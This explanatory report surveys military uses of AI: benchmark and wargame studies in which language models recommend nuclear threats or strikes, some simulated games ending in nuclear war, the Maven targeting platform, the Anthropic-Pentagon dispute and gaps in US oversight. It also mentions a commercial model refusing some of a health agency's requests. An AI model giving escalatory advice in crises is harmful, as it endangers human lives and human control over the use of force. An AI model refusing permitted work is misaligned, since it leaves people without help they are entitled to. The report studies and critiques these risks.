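In the largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, with no opponent to play against, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

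Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their results can be roughly compared. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. With a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, about 20% of games that long would include a nuclear strike, but all of GPT-5.2's deadline games did. The extra turns alone cannot explain the gap, so the opponent, the deadline and the rules probably explain most of it. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how GPT-5.2 would advise a real government.

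Answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. An earlier benchmark, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found more escalatory advice for the United States, Britain and France than for China. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and the earlier one was not limited to nuclear questions. Some differences between countries may also be sensible, since Pakistan's actual policy relies on threatening early nuclear use, while China's policy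 rules it out.

### The same game with human experts

Researchers need to know what people would have done before they can call a model too aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models responded to the same crisis scenario. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier group faces a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players advise the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then kills Chinese crew members by mistake, and players must plan what to do next.

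Players could choose from 21 actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Payne summarises this study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than people, but omits that they recommended holding fire more often.

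Matching the experts on most actions also gives limited reassurance, because the count of matches gives firing on Chinese boats the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 came closest to the experts by this count but was more likely to fire than the other two models. It became even more likely to fire when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list.

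Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to imitate a team of people rather than give the best advice. The imitation was poor in some ways. The simulated advisers hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. A government that rehearsed a crisis with such a model could miss the arguments that real advisers would have.

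### Would leaders follow the advice?

There is very little evidence on whether AI advice could push leaders into a war. Lushenko's survey of senior US officers measured only attitudes, and the experiments on aircraft recognition and drone strikes tested individuals making tactical choices. A head of government usually has more time than a drone operator and can question many advisers.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took technology and regional experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, rather than simply accepting its proposals. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI might slow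 decisions down.

That was a single discussion of a hypothetical AI system, among people who had come to think about AI. Officials who had used a good system every day for two years might ask fewer questions. One participant compared having AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior staff might hesitate to contradict either. Erskine and Miller add that fluent answers can make software seem to have weighed the ethics of a decision, which could tempt leaders to hand responsibility for that decision to the software.

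An adversary's use of AI could also lead leaders to escalate, even if they take no advice from AI themselves. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two survey experiments with US national security experts. According to Chivvis and Kavanagh, participants were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

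None of these studies gave leaders a working AI adviser and recorded whether it changed their decision to use force. Such an experiment would still miss part of the problem, because leaders rarely see the software's answers themselves. They see memos from staff who may have used it, much as officers saw a normal-looking report about the Chinese ship. Staff can also use AI to support a decision they have already made. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The leader might then see only that recommendation, presented with confidence, and not know that the official had received four other answers.

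### What Petrov needed

The usual reassurance is that a person will make the final decision. Keating suggests that people who say this are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computerised warning system reported missiles launched from the United States. Petrov correctly judged that the warning was false and did not pass it on as a real attack.

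Petrov could spend some of the first few minutes doubting the alarm because a missile can take almost 30 minutes to arrive. He also had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve many more than the five missiles it showed. The satellite system was also new, and ground radars showed nothing.

The radars mattered because they were a separate source of evidence. Suppose a real attack happens on one night in 100,000 and the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the satellites never miss an attack, only about 1% of their alarms are real. If the radars would detect nine attacks out of ten but show nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 0.1%. But radars can detect missiles only after the missiles rise above the horizon, so an officer who must report within two minutes can't use this check.

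Petrov also had to be willing to disobey his instructions, which were to report what the system showed. His superiors later reprimanded him, officially for failing to keep the log. A more obedient officer with the same doubts might have passed the warning on. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would then have launched their missiles or doubted the warning themselves.

Disobedience is a safeguard only when there is good reason for it. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well that night but failed completely in a real attack.

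Modern software could hide some of the evidence Petrov relied on. If it combined satellite and radar data into a single message, such as "attack, 95% likely", the officer would not know that the radars had detected nothing. But good software might have taken the lack of radar detections into account and never raised the alarm. The safest design would show the officer both the combined estimate and the separate readings.

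### What the 2024 statement leaves out

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some commitment of this kind, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions.

These commitments cover who makes the decision but not how that person learns what is happening. A president could keep to the US-China statement and still order a nuclear strike after AI wrongly identified a missile launch, wrote the intelligence summary and ranked the possible responses. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot preparations for one or select a response.

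The two countries can more easily promise that humans will keep final authority than promise to limit the AI that shapes what leaders see. They can make the first promise without revealing how their warning systems work or giving up a tool that might be useful. The second would require them to decide which systems to cover, which is hard because even software that translates an intercepted call could change a president's mind.

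The statement is also limited to nuclear weapons. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a conventional operation, and a war between nuclear powers could begin with an incident just as small.

### How AI could calm a crisis

Some of these tools could make war less likely. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that leaders could use AI to challenge a plan that everyone already likes, or to find options that nobody has raised. The advice does not have to be right to be useful in this way. If an AI system raises the possibility that an adversary's troop movements are only an exercise, officials can look into it whether or not they trust the software.

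AI could also recommend more restraint than leaders would otherwise show. Opponents may exploit that restraint, as they did in Payne's game after learning that GPT-5.2 would not hit back. But the game measured success by territory, and a country that loses a province but avoids a nuclear war may have made the better choice. In one crisis without a deadline, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

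Predicting an adversary's behaviour would also help, if the predictions were accurate when they mattered most. In two of Payne's deadline games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. In both games, GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out nuclear war. A human analyst could make the same mistake, because an adversary's past behaviour is a poor guide once its situation has changed.

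Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will reduce errors and give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking its output could use up the time gained. For example, if software detects a launch five minutes sooner but officers need eight extra minutes to find out why it raised the alarm, leaders have three minutes less to decide.

Software that raised fewer false alarms would still be valuable even if it made officers less careful, as long as it was no more likely to miss a real attack. Suppose the current system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch nine of them, so one gets through. Better software raises only one, but officers have grown used to trusting it and have a 50% chance of catching the error. The expected number that get through falls from one to 0.5. Even if officers stopped checking completely, it would only return to one.

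## How do contractors shape what militaries know about their AI?

An officer deciding whether to believe a computer's warning needs to know how often the software is wrong and under what conditions. When a military buys its AI, much of that knowledge stays with the supplier, which built the system, ran the early tests and employs the people who can explain an odd result. The military knows what its staff use the system for and what happened after they acted on its output. Over-reliance becomes more likely when neither side has both kinds of knowledge.

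### How Maven became hard to leave

Dependence on a supplier usually builds gradually. A unit tries a product because it saves time. Staff then move their data into it, write procedures around it and stop maintaining the old tools. Suppose a headquarters pays $10 million a year for a platform and a rival offers an equally good one for $8 million. If retraining staff and moving the data costs $12 million, the switch takes six years to pay for itself. In the meantime, the supplier can be slow to share its test results without much risk of losing the customer.

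Google worked on the early image-recognition software for Project Maven. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, the company decided not to renew the contract. Other companies continued the project, and Palantir became the supplier of the platform now called the Maven Smart System. In 2022, officials were dividing up the project and Congress was holding up the transition, according to *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

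Losing Palantir now would be much more disruptive than losing Google was. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion. Harper reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. That status normally brings a place in the long-term budget. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

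Stable funding pays for maintenance and training. But Croxton reported that Maven has already replaced six to ten older systems. Analysts who run an old system beside a new one can notice when their outputs differ. Once the old system is gone, analysts lose that check and the easiest way to stop using the new one.

### Who says Maven works?

Most public claims about Maven's performance come from officials who bought it or run it.

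| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people can match a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, an outside researcher, from Army exercises | How many targets were wrong |
| Image models "meet or exceed" human performance | Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran them | Any published test |
| About 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts | Pentagon data published in 2024 | How later versions perform |
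| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | How many were the right targets |

None of these is an independent test of whether Maven helps people choose the right targets. Probasco's comparison has also changed as others have repeated it. Kahn and colleagues write that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100". That is also the ratio of 2,000 people to 20 in Probasco's comparison, so a finding about staff numbers may have become a claim about speed and accuracy.

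Customers can be candid about a product's weaknesses. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, said in November that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). His comparison is more useful than general praise because it shows users which task deserves more caution, but he gave no error rates for either.

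### When operators' feedback comes too late

Even an honest supplier can build a dangerous system if it learns too late how people will use it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces several military accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Operators give feedback only near the end, when changes are expensive.

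In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in the software of the Patriot missile defense system grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for long without restarting it. A Patriot battery then failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

Ding also finds an earlier cause for the confusion aboard the Vincennes. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued that the Aegis display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not add this, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, sometimes in their heads. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The official investigation report on the shootdown mentions the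 ship's captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA.

The third accident Ding discusses is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. Investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering had made mistakes more likely. The Navy's experts on how people use equipment had played no part in its redesign. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls.

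For contrast, Ding looks at the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development team, which worked closely with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

Ding's strongest evidence is that people had identified several of these faults before anyone died. The four cases, all American, show less clearly how much the waterfall method raises the risk of accidents. The three accidents also involved other failures, such as an exhausted and poorly trained crew on the McCain. Ding chose cases that had ended in disaster, and the military bought many other systems the same way without such accidents. Kabul was a single mission, and Ding notes that the consequences of failure were different there. Kessel Run was also part of the Air Force, so its success may owe as much to working in-house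 as to frequent feedback.

Maven's development looks more like Kessel Run's than Aegis's. Soldiers worked with its developers, and Stanley told Harper that operators rework the process to improve it. Such feedback should help with awkward screens and missing functions, but it often follows a failure. Palantir added a check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike in Minab. Frequent updates can also make earlier test results out of date, which is part of the problem that Schmidt, Guertin and Robert examine in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*.

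### A commercial model in classified work

Unlike a system such as Patriot, which a contractor builds for a specific military job, a general-purpose language model has behaviors it acquired in training for other customers. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the agency's requests. A refusal is easy to notice, but if a model misreads an abbreviation in an intercepted message, its answer may look normal.

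Anthropic offers a version of Claude called Claude Gov for national security work. Before staff can use a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the companies that host the model test how secure it is and how it answers prompts that imitate real tasks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

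This keeps the testing independent of the supplier and protects secrets, but it also means that Anthropic does not learn how Claude fails in classified work unless someone tells it. Palantir, which built Claude into Maven, knows how the platform feeds information to the model, and the Pentagon knows which decisions followed. If a false summary contributes to a bad strike, investigators may need evidence from all three. The tests are also limited by their prompts. A model that passed a test on summarizing shipping reports might later be used to rank targets, and the earlier result would be little evidence of how well it does that.

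### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also accepted that the Pentagon, rather than a private company, makes military decisions.

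The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during fighting, or hide biases in it. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

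On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The next day, US forces attacked Iran while Claude was still built into Maven. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Michael nonetheless wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

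Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. In April the same court had declined to suspend the supply-risk designation, citing its reluctance to manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later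 ruled for the Pentagon stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Every supplier's model is unpredictable, so unpredictability alone can't justify excluding one company. But it gives the Pentagon a better argument than the fear of remote sabotage does. If tests cannot reveal everything about a model, the buyer has to trust whoever trained it to some extent. Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered model only partly removes that need for trust, since the next version comes from the same company. However, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the government was still discussing joint work on a newer model after the designation.

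On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Learning to trust a different model

Michael said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon's March order had allowed 180 days, which ended around 1 September, so the move was slightly late. Replacing Maven itself would probably take much longer, because staff work in Maven all day while the language model runs in the background.

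Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers protects the military if one leaves or falls behind. But each model fails in its own way, and users who have learned where one is weak may check the wrong things when another replaces it.

In the invented example below, staff handle 100 translations and 100 cargo lists. They know the old model is bad at cargo lists, so they check only those and catch 80% of the errors in them. After the switch to the new model, they still check only the cargo lists.

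| Model | Errors in translations | Errors in cargo lists | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| New, equally accurate overall | 20 | 2 | About 20 |
| New, half as many errors | 10 | 1 | About 10 |

Even with the model that makes half as many errors, more errors get past the staff until they change what they check. They could discover this fairly quickly. If 10% of the translations are wrong, someone who carefully checks 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. It would therefore be worth checking everything for a short period after each change of model, but this is hard to fit in during a war.

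Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither preference nor speed shows how often the models are wrong. Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. That rule makes people practise, but also has them use a new model before they know its weaknesses.

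### What Microsoft could see

To limit how militaries use their products, suppliers need to know when a customer breaks the rules. Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military suggests that they often don't. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own computers.

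In August The Guardian and its reporting partners revealed that Unit 8200 of Israeli intelligence was storing a vast collection of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review, which supported parts of the reporting, and in September cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files, so it could see what the customer had bought but not which calls had contributed to a strike. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

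Anthropic had even less information about classified work than Microsoft, which ran the cloud service itself. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. This finding weakens the government's claim that Anthropic could veto an operation, but it also means the limits would have protected people only if the Pentagon chose to honour them.

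### Who should set the limits?

Elected governments have the better claim to decide how armed forces fight, because voters can remove them. Companies answer mainly to their owners and can change their principles. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and now helps supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. A military also can't plan an operation around a product whose terms may change halfway through.

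But democratic control involves legislatures and courts as well as the head of the Pentagon, and Congress could write either of Anthropic's limits into law. One limit depends on whether Claude can reliably select targets, a technical question. The company has useful evidence on this, and the military could repeat its tests. The other limit raises the political question of how far a government may watch its own citizens. Anthropic has no special authority to settle that question, though it can decline to sell a product for such surveillance.

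The Pentagon could have respected both positions by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. A formal exclusion also stops contractors from supplying the Pentagon with Claude inside other products, which is a reasonable aim for sensitive systems. But that aim does not explain why Hegseth first announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

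The dispute may also affect what suppliers are willing to tell the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. They may have had none, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its government business has a reason to keep quiet about doubts about its own product. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry group CCIA argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might get them excluded. The government can reply that it objected to the restrictions and Anthropic's conduct, and that suppliers remain free to report faults. Future contracts could make that clear by requiring companies to disclose known failures and protecting them when they do, while leaving decisions about use to the government and the law.

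## Who oversees military AI, and what does secrecy keep from them?

If a company can't see how a military uses its model, it can't warn anyone when staff start to trust the model too much, so someone in government has to notice. In the United States, that could be an official who enforces the rules on autonomy, an office that tests weapons or studies civilian deaths, or an auditor who works for Congress. Most of them see only part of what happens, because the main US rule on autonomy leaves out software that recommends targets and much of the evidence about errors is classified.

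### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which for some weapons may mean only the decision to launch. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. In a letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Gallego (2026) notes that the directive also requires weapons to work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow someone to end an attack.

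An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from a group of senior officials, once before development and again before troops can use it. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against mass attack do not need that approval if an operator supervises them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it either. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile may steer itself to a ship chosen by a sailor. A semi-autonomous weapon may include software that points out and ranks possible targets, as long as a person makes the selection.

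The directive doesn't cover Maven, because it governs weapon systems and Maven isn't one. Suppose a drone's controls contain an image-recognition model that suggests targets to the pilot. The directive requires the military to test the whole weapon, including whether the pilot can understand what the controls show. If the same model runs in a headquarters, and an analyst accepts its suggestion and sends the coordinates to a missile unit, the directive applies to the missile but not to the model.

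Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that this software shapes a decision before a person sees it, and that officials have neglected it because they assume it leaves human judgement intact. They want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and to require careful human review of every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Under the second rule, spending 20 minutes on each target at each of four stages would take 1,333 hours for a list of 1,000. A headquarters could comply only by adding staff or attacking fewer targets, and would need an exception for incoming missiles.

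President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year. Gallego worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less room for judgement. The requirements described above are from the 2023 version.

Trump's memorandum also rescinded one that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A framework issued with Biden's memorandum had set minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI in national security, whether or not the AI was part of a weapon.

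### What the law of war asks of the person who approves

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If in doubt about a home or school, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption.

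Under these rules, an officer may rely on software, as they may on an informant, if they act as a reasonable commander would with the time and information available. When AI nominates a target, the officer needs to know roughly how reliable the software is for that kind of target and to check any other evidence within reach. If a drone is already circling above a parked truck, the officer should take a second look, but that may not be feasible if the truck is launching rockets.

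Headquarters can control what is feasible, though. A reviewer with three minutes for each target can truthfully say there was no time to telephone another unit. But the duty also binds the people who planned the operation, and they may have been able to allow an hour for each target by attacking fewer. They might answer that more of their own soldiers would have died in a slower campaign, which is sometimes true, though outsiders can rarely tell when it is.

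Criminal courts seldom settle how much checking is enough, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who carelessly but sincerely believed a false label may therefore have committed no crime, even if the attack was unlawful and the state is responsible for it.

### What governments have promised each other

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is one of the few international texts that address over-reliance directly. Its signatories say that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

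The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the training. Training also does little to help a reviewer who understands the software's weaknesses but has 1,000 targets to check.

Governments are not close to a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a program like Maven, which leaves the attack to people.

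Britain's rules are broader than the American directive. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, covers AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, which would include target-recommendation software. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. But the directive is internal policy, so the ministry can change it and mostly checks its own compliance.

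### Faster adoption, fewer overseers

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the strategy as putting the department on a "wartime footing". The strategy set new timelines for AI development and called for an "AI first" force. It also called for Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

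GAO notes that the Pentagon created Responsible AI partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that people hesitate to use software they don't trust. But Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that by February 2026 the division in charge of it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

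That reorganisation began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved its AI office under the head of research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but its chief now has to go through the head of research and engineering to reach the deputy secretary.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives more of the auditors' findings. The council where different parts of the military discuss problems with AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said the council could have helped with difficulties they ran into during the gap. It now meets again but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

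The auditors also asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. A unit that doesn't monitor its software may keep trusting an accuracy figure that is no longer true.

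The survey shows that some of the people responsible for military AI could not answer a basic question about it. Its ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy.

The Pentagon now tests weapons, as well as software, with fewer people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The office has since regained some of its staff.

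The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025, or about 1.4 for each post before the cut and 5.8 for each of the 30 posts that remained. The actual workload was heavier because some posts are administrative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the weapons they were assigned. The staff said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

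### The civilian-protection programme

Testing can show how often a system is wrong on a test range, but to learn how often it is wrong in war, someone has to investigate strikes afterwards and pass on what they find. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires it to operate.

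Officials designed these actions to address human mistakes, but several would also have helped with over-reliance on AI. The plan called for "red teams", staff who would challenge a target's identification before a strike. It also called for operations and intelligence staff to express certainty in a standard way, which might stop "possibly military" from turning into "military" as a report moves between them. Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and put it into mission rehearsals.

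A redacted report dated 13 May by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). That month, two senior officials separately proposed deep cuts. By April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped. The Army halted funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025. The center lost many of its staff and leaders.

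The programme had problems before the proposals, and keeping the money would not have solved all of them. Fourteen parts of the department had struggled to hire and train people. Until December 2024, the committee in charge did not say who was responsible for each action. The committee also relied on a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate.

The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department "may not comply" with a policy the law requires, because it lacks many of the people and tools it had planned to use. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* overstates this finding, saying the inspector general found that the Pentagon is violating federal law.

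Wes Bryant led assessments of civilian harm at the center and was one of more than 30 people forced out in 2025. He told The Intercept (2026) that the center has "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations". His removal gives him a reason to be critical, but if he is right, the center's remaining experts could publish good guidance without learning whether a targeting cell had followed it.

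### How a mistake stays hidden

Secrecy makes all of these jobs harder. Suppose an image-recognition model starts labelling water tankers as rocket-fuel trucks when the air is dusty. An analyst at one headquarters notices and begins checking every rocket-fuel label.

The analyst's note stays on a classified network. Another unit using the same model may continue to trust the label because it works on a different network or belongs to an ally that is not allowed to see the note. Even American staff with clearances sometimes cannot check. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent told the auditors that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The government collects inventories of AI uses from other federal agencies, but GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt.

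Outside experts might have found the fault before the analyst did. The US standards agency NIST publishes error rates for many companies' face-recognition programs, so a police force or a defence lawyer can look them up. Outsiders cannot look up the tanker model's error rates, because the test images are secret and the supplier may hold some of the results. The public figures for Maven's accuracy conflict, and independent researchers cannot rerun the tests to find out which are right.

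The unit that never saw the note then attacks a tanker and kills its driver. Investigators discover the false label, but their report is classified, so other users of the model may not learn about the error. The Pentagon's review of the Minab school strike and the second review of the Barisha attack are still unpublished. A classified report can reach people with clearances, but only if someone thinks to send it to them.

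When the military announces a strike without mentioning AI, researchers can't study strikes involving AI as a group, and legislators can't ask why the same label keeps appearing in fatal mistakes. The military itself may not know whether AI was involved, as after the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student.

The driver's family could probably have corrected the error most easily. They have the delivery records and know which wells the driver used. But nobody has told them that the attack depended on what the tanker was carrying, so they don't know the records matter. In the Barisha case, investigators apparently did not even contact the survivor.

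Secrecy can make a fault much less likely to be found. Suppose that five groups (the first headquarters, other units, outside testers, journalists and victims' families) each have an independent 30% chance of spotting the tanker fault within a month. The chance that at least one group spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If secrecy leaves only the first headquarters, the chance falls to 30%. The real chances are unknown and would not be fully independent, but removing four groups would still matter.

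Outsiders can correct the official record when they have enough information. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report on civilian casualties in 2025, in which the US military accepted that it had killed civilians in three incidents in Yemen. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military. By the official count, 153 people in total died in them.

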